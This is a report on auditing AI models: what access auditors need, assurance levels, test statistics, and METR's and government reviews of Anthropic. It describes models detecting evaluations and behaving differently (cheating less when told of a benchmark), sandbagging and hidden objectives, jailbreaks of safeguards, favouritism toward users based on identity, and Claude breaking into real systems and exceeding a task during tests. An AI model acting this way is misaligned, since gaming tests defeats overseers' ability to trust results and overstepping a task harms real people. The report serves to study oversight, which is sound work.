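- The auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe in itself or whether a separate filter is blocking its worst answers.
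- A model's explanation of its own decision is often not the real reason for it.
- A developer that knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

White-box access allows stronger tests than black-box access. Software can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to fail, so the auditor doesn't have to guess. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities return. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word.

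Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing for bias by checking whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples, but white-box access also lets the auditor check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's activations. If the user's politics can't be detected there, that is better evidence of equal treatment than any number of similar answers.

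They also propose "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and internal test results. An ethics audit probably depends more on this access than on access to the weights, because auditors can't learn by prompting a model whether callers agreed to the use of their transcripts or what a contractor paid its staff.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of AI system, show how the system behaves, and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not sufficient.

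The experiments support Casper and colleagues' case for some kinds of access more than for others. The team without weights or training data failed to find the hidden objective, and the best method against sandbagging required permission to train the model. But in *AuditBench*, tools for inspecting activations did worse than the best black-box tools. Even those black-box tools needed more access than an ordinary chat window, which does not let a user remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. For an auditor negotiating access with a developer, training data and permission to fine-tune are currently more useful than access to the activations.

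### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers object that their weights or trade secrets could leak if auditors get deeper access. This concern is serious because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal remedies.

The technical remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. The auditor can run white-box tests through an interface that does not allow copying the weights, or write the tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design, because some innocent-looking outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would have to settle disputes about which requests are too risky.

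Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal remedies familiar from financial auditing include confidentiality agreements, conflict-of-interest rules and penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues note that a developer's employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should also protect the auditor by preventing the developer from watching the tests and preparing for them. They report that OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in public use. They want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason, which would stop a company from improving its report by hiding evidence.

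### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each report state one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The level shows how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so a report that finds serious problems could still have a high level.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
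|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of the model; the company's statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
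| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They were unsure about the two higher levels but thought they might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 for the most advanced companies.

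The scale is for audits of safety and security, and an ethics auditor would need to adapt it. At level 1, the company tells the auditor about training but does not show them the data, so an auditor would not have found the telephone numbers in Alderbrook's transcripts. Questions about consent and labour therefore call for level 2 access, even if the rest of the audit is brief. With only eight weeks before release, Alderbrook's auditor could probably justify level 2 confidence for the transcripts and level 1 for most other subjects.

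### Models that recognise a test

Even when auditors have full access, a model may behave differently in a test than it will with the public if it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors.

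Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so this result is probably an upper limit on their ability. A model might never consider the question during an actual test. The ability to recognize tests is spreading. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

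Auditors need to know whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, the model's internals linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reports little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

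*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that allowed cheating, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers only one task and one such sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

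In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use.

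The two findings may be compatible. The sentence in peralice's experiment told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which strongly hinted at the test's purpose. A model that guesses the purpose of a test may behave unusually well, while one that guesses wrongly may ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about something else. An auditor therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use.

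Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish, beside each result, how easily models recognise the test. An auditor can also make tests more realistic by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing its last reply and having the new model write one. This is a good use of a developer's records if users' privacy is protected, but it is only a partial solution. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced several messages, the earlier model's influence affected whether a conversation looked like a test.

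### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also recognise the person using it. In August 2026 the AI research group Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, other celebrities, and ordinary members of the public. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

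On average, Claude was slightly less confident and graded answers slightly more harshly with well-known people in AI than with the public. For instance, its confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower. The invented employees had a similar but smaller effect.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and on borderline requests it was 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of language models, the model was 14 points more likely to show suspicion and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought different treatment or that developers had intended it.

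The effect extends beyond Claude. In a wider comparison of 24 models, Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. An auditor would rarely have noticed the effect from the models' written reasoning, since Claude mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials in the main experiment.

Most of these effects are small, and the study mainly measured what models wrote in reply to fixed prompts, not how they carried out important work. Still, a model may behave slightly differently for an auditor who logs in with a work address at a well-known safety organisation than it does for the public. Auditors can easily guard against this by running the same tests from several accounts, including some that look like ordinary customers' accounts. It would also make sense for audits to test how a model responds to users' identities, because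 a model that helps its developer's staff more readily than its critics has a fairness problem.

### Wording and language

Small changes to the wording of a question can affect a model's response more than the choice of model does. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models and six speech models would disclose that they were AI when a user asked. Among the text models, the disclosure rate for direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in the responses, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%.

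The institute built its test from questions written by people, which were far more varied than machine-written ones. In ambiguous situations, only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. An auditor who repeated one clear question 1,000 times would have measured the response to that question very precisely but learned little about responses to the others.

A model's answers to questions about values may also depend on the user's own views. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a study in which all 21 models changed their answers to match the user's bias. An auditor who asks a political question once, without context, could therefore record a neutral answer that few users with strong political views would see. The values a model expresses can also vary with language. Zhong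 and colleagues cite research in which Claude emphasised rigour more in English than in Hindi.

The hiring test on Alderbrook's model used a single set of instructions, so the gap of 3 percentage points might be 1 point or 6 with different instructions. The auditor should repeat the test with perhaps 20 versions of the instructions, written by people who recruit staff, and publish the range as well as the average. For a model on sale in several countries, native speakers should write the questions in each language, because translated questions still reflect the English author's idea of what people ask.

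### What 1,000 clean results can prove

If the auditor avoids all these problems, runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. This is because the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, where *p* is the true failure rate, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. For any large number of tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

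At 100 million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures.

| Tests with no failures | Highest likely failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a test of this size can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and 100 million uses would produce around 10,000 cases. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm. It would hardly matter for clumsy jokes, but it would be disastrous for responses that encouraged suicidal people to act.

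The limit is higher for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 tests are in Welsh, a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% for Welsh speakers. Unreliable marking also raises the limit, which doubles to about 0.6% if the marker misses half of all failures. And 1,000 small variations on ten questions are not 1,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the rest well too.

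The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will do with the model, but nobody has a list of those uses before release. Customers will hold longer conversations than the auditor did, connect the model to email and databases, and use it for purposes the developer never considered. Some will search for failures and share the prompts that cause them. The developer may also update the model after the audit.

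An auditor would usually learn more from a small number of varied tests than from many tests of the same kind. Ten thousand English benchmark questions, for example, don't show how a model behaves in a two-hour conversation in Welsh. A small, closely watched release would also help, because it replaces guesses about how people will use the model with a sample of real use.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, Alderbrook's auditor could report that the model revealed no personal details in 1,000 English-language requests, drawn at random from customers' use of the previous model, instead of certifying that it does not reveal them. The finding would cover the version tested, without internet access, and would expire when Alderbrook changed the version or gave it internet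 access.

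## Interviews with auditors and reports of audits at companies

Experiments can show whether a method finds a planted fault, but in a real audit the company decides which documents the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and often what the auditor may publish. Evidence of how these decisions affect audits comes from surveys and interviews with auditors, and from a few accounts of audits and reviews at named companies. One of the fullest accounts of an ethics audit comes from the drug maker AstraZeneca, which does not sell language models. Among companies that do, Anthropic has had the most detailed outside reviews, but these deal with catastrophic risk.

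### What auditors report

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits, collected 152 anonymous survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with 34 people in seven countries about ethics audits at private companies. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and held 27 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with 35 people at 24 organisations.

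Auditors lacked agreed standards. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to check a company's claim that someone has audited its product. The people Schiff and colleagues interviewed struggled to interpret new rules because there were few established practices to copy. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

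Auditors also had difficulty getting evidence, sometimes because it did not exist in a usable form. Some auditors in the study by Schiff and colleagues had clients who lacked the data and technical systems that an audit needs. The auditors in New York knew that the records existed but had to press software vendors for them.

Schiff and colleagues attribute much of the field's growth to companies preparing for laws that would encourage or require audits. As a result, ethics audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which regulators tend to treat as technical risks, and mostly ignored other principles. An auditor who examined a large model the same way would probably neglect its effects on labour and the environment.

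The people affected by AI systems had little part in the audits. Schiff and colleagues found that audits tended to lack serious involvement by outsiders, any measure of success, and a public report. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend involving the people most likely to be harmed and giving them a standard way to report harm. Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors have many tools for evaluating a system but too little help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results.

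Newer studies have tested ways to fill this gap. In *WeAudit* (2025), ordinary users looked for harmful output from generative AI, and ten professional evaluators of such systems then judged whether the users' reports were useful to them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four practitioners from online retail read records of audits people had done with an AI assistant and explained what else they would need to know before acting on a finding. These samples can help improve a tool but are too small to describe the profession as a whole.

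The larger studies have limits too. Ojewale and colleagues recruited people through their own professional contacts and those contacts' suggestions, so they may have missed auditors whom researchers rarely meet. They held 22 interviews with people in North America and five with people in Europe. Raji co-wrote both this study and the 2022 survey, so the two may have drawn on some of the same people. Auditors who sell audits also stand to gain financially from a law that requires them.

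The complaints about access and standards are still credible, because they come from auditors with different employers and match what happened in New York. But interviews can't show how often audits go wrong, or whether a system harmed fewer people after an audit, which would require measuring the system before and after.

### The ethics audit at AstraZeneca

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe an ethics audit at AstraZeneca, which they observed from inside the company for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. The company had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects.

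In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published five principles: the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The company then broke these down into more concrete statements, wrote an internal guide for developers and set up a board to review high-risk uses. It hired a large professional services firm to check whether its business areas were following the principles. The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021.

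The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected AI projects. They interviewed managers and read sample documents, but did not inspect code or datasets or test any model. One employee could not see "what this has to do with AI". An audit like this at Alderbrook might have shown that the company had a rule about removing callers' details from its transcripts, but it would not have found the 40 telephone numbers.

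Mökander and Floridi defend auditing processes because such audits need less access to trade secrets and can improve systems that the company has not built yet. They concede that these audits cannot verify claims about how a self-learning system will affect people over time. An ethics audit of a large model has to address such claims, so it would also need technical tests.

### What was hard, and what changed

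AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what counted as AI. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. The company's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared extra paperwork for systems that had worked well for years.

The company used examples instead of a definition to show which systems its rules covered. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into clinical trial groups, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. This approach was practical, but it made it difficult to compile a full inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to suggest projects for close review.

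Relying on managers to suggest projects for audit is a serious weakness, because a manager has little reason to suggest the most troubling one. A complete internal register would have let the auditors choose for themselves. Registration can improve an audit in this way even if the register lists only project names.

The business areas also worked independently and understood risk differently. Researchers tended to think of patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. The company had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year spreading them internally, yet some employees still did not know about the compliance document at the time of the audit.

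Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. The auditors asked how developers had collected and cleaned the training data, but an employee in charge of one such system had tried and failed to get the data. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's purchasing process. Otherwise, a business area could avoid awkward questions by buying a system instead of building it.

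Much of the observed change came before the auditors arrived. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show to an auditor. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal.

The most useful conversations during the audit came from open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics in such work is to prompt discussion, not to decide whether a system is ethical. That suits a report written for a company's own managers, as this one was. Customers and regulators can't join the discussion, so they need to be told whether the system is ethical.

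The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of an audit, not to measure its effect on AI systems, so readers cannot tell from their study whether AstraZeneca's systems became fairer or safer. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the university administered, and state that the research was independent. AstraZeneca also volunteered for the audit and had money, existing quality controls and a reason to cooperate. A developer that resisted would probably be much harder to audit.

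### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models and has published several reviews of their developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's later reviews of Anthropic contain more of the reasoning that an audit report needs.

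In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The review covered only this kind of risk. It did not examine bias, privacy, consent or labour, as a full ethics audit would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, based this case on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic also argued that its safeguards would probably limit most kinds of serious harm if a model did misbehave.

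Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

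The reviewer's reasons for agreeing with the company matter more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe only because it lacks the capability to do much harm, the reassurance weakens with each new model. A bare "pass" or a press release stating that an independent reviewer agreed with the company would have hidden those reasons.

METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's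 own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

By November METR was more concerned. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of 15 July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

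As at AstraZeneca, preparing for outside review led Anthropic to examine itself more closely, which was an unplanned benefit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

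These reviews cannot show that METR's judgements were correct. Researchers who plant a fault in an experiment know the right answer, but nobody knows how large the risk from Anthropic's models was in July. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was small, because even a fairly large risk would usually not have led to one.

### Government tests

Government institutes test some models before release but do not decide whether developers may release them. In autumn 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, both since renamed, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The American institute also tried publicly known ways to get around the model's built-in safeguards, and most of them worked.

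The institutes published their results about a month after the release and called them preliminary because they had limited time. They measured the model but did not judge whether Anthropic should release it, so this was an evaluation and not an audit. They also did not test for bias or truthfulness.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations.

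The institute published a report on 4 August and has stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. In October it and Anthropic released separate investigations on the same day. Separate accounts are more useful than a single one, especially when both organisations have something to explain. The case shows that an auditor can cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent, so an audit plan should specify what the model may access and who can stop the test.

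Private evaluators also assess models before release. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An ethics auditor working under the same terms could run a hiring test like the one on Alderbrook's model, but would have to rely on the company's account of the training data.

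### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 12 September 2026 that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished models. Amodei, who also called for slower AI development in the essay, compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

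Anthropic started giving outside evaluators internal access in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

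Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's idea was "extremely naive". Auditors who have a badge and a desk at the company and go to Friday staff drinks make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

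Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Embedding evaluators in a company provides that access, but the difficulty is to keep them from becoming friends with the staff. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would help, although each new team would need time to learn how its company works. Alternatively, people who have never worked at the company could write the final judgement from the evidence that the embedded team collects.

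Embedded evaluators can also see how a model behaves in ordinary use. Transluce found that models respond differently to different users, so Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such sampling does not help anticipate new problems. Auditors need tests to cover situations that have not happened yet, and samples to check whether the tests were realistic.

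SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further than Chiodo and rejects the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. SE Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

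METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including its criticism of the August risk report, which suggests that it is some check on the company. These findings don't show what a reviewer with legal powers and no friends in the industry would have found. The lack of legal powers is a more serious problem than the friendships, because a voluntary arrangement is most likely to end when the findings are worst.

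### What the company can remove

Amodei's proposal let Anthropic redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo thought the safety argument was lost as soon as the first proposal included a right to redact. Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Amodei had already promised that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the October terms also give the company no veto over METR's findings. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. METR therefore has to trust the company's judgement in the most important cases.

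METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave both sides some evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

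*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR learned from its access between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

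Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can't check this, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of the conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

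METR's terms varied considerably from one piece of work to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Company information, and the model for ten business days | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review (October) | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though it removed nothing |
| Research speed assessment (November) | Scores of unreleased models, internal measurements and staff | Redact non-public information, and it removed most of the best evidence |

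The October review was published in full but the November assessment was not, probably because METR had seen far more information in November. Deeper access gives an auditor better evidence, but it also exposes more information that the company will want to keep private.

This would be a particular problem for an ethics audit, because questions about consent, copyright and contractors' pay all concern how a company trains its models, and Anthropic gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material. A developer could remove the names of its data suppliers from a report without breaking any promise about unfavourable findings. Someone other than the developer should therefore settle disputes over redactions. A regulator or retired judge could read the full text in confidence and check that each deletion fits the agreed categories.

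### Who pays

AstraZeneca paid its own auditor, as most audited companies do. *Outsider Oversight* finds clear precedents in other kinds of auditing where auditors lost their independence because the audited company chose, paid or employed them.

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its work, and it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It does accept free use of the companies' models for research. SE Gyges argues that this access is worth millions of dollars, but concedes that METR would never resell it. An evaluator has to use the model, so free use is a smaller concern than a fee, provided that the company can't withdraw access after a critical report.

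SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The post contains no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR, and Anthropic would find it hard to exploit such an indirect link. Still, auditors should disclose such connections in their audit reports, so that readers don't have to learn about them from critics.

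Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but non-profits can't operate without funding, and philanthropic money for AI safety comes partly from people who have invested in AI. Public money or a levy on all large developers would avoid both problems. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

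### Too few auditors

Even with secure funding, there may not be enough people to do the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) complains that the new state law "describes a profession that does not exist". SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people.

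Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. This requirement is probably too strict for an audit that samples a company's work, but it explains why a small team of generalists would struggle. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adds that auditors need suitable expertise and consistent methods as well as access. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman also warned that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, since good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

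Accounting firms could supply more people quickly, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* expects traditional auditors to shape much of the market, along with standards bodies and venture capital. Accounting firms have experience in checking records and controls, as was done at AstraZeneca, but less in finding a hidden objective in a model or judging whether a chatbot manipulates people. A mixed team would work better, with accountants to check the contracts and logs, engineers to test the model, and specialists for subjects such as labour or child safety.

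AstraZeneca's audit took 2,000 hours. Doing that much work in the eight weeks Alderbrook had would take about six people working full-time, counting both the auditors and the company's own staff, and would not include testing the model. Such a team would be expensive to assemble for one release.
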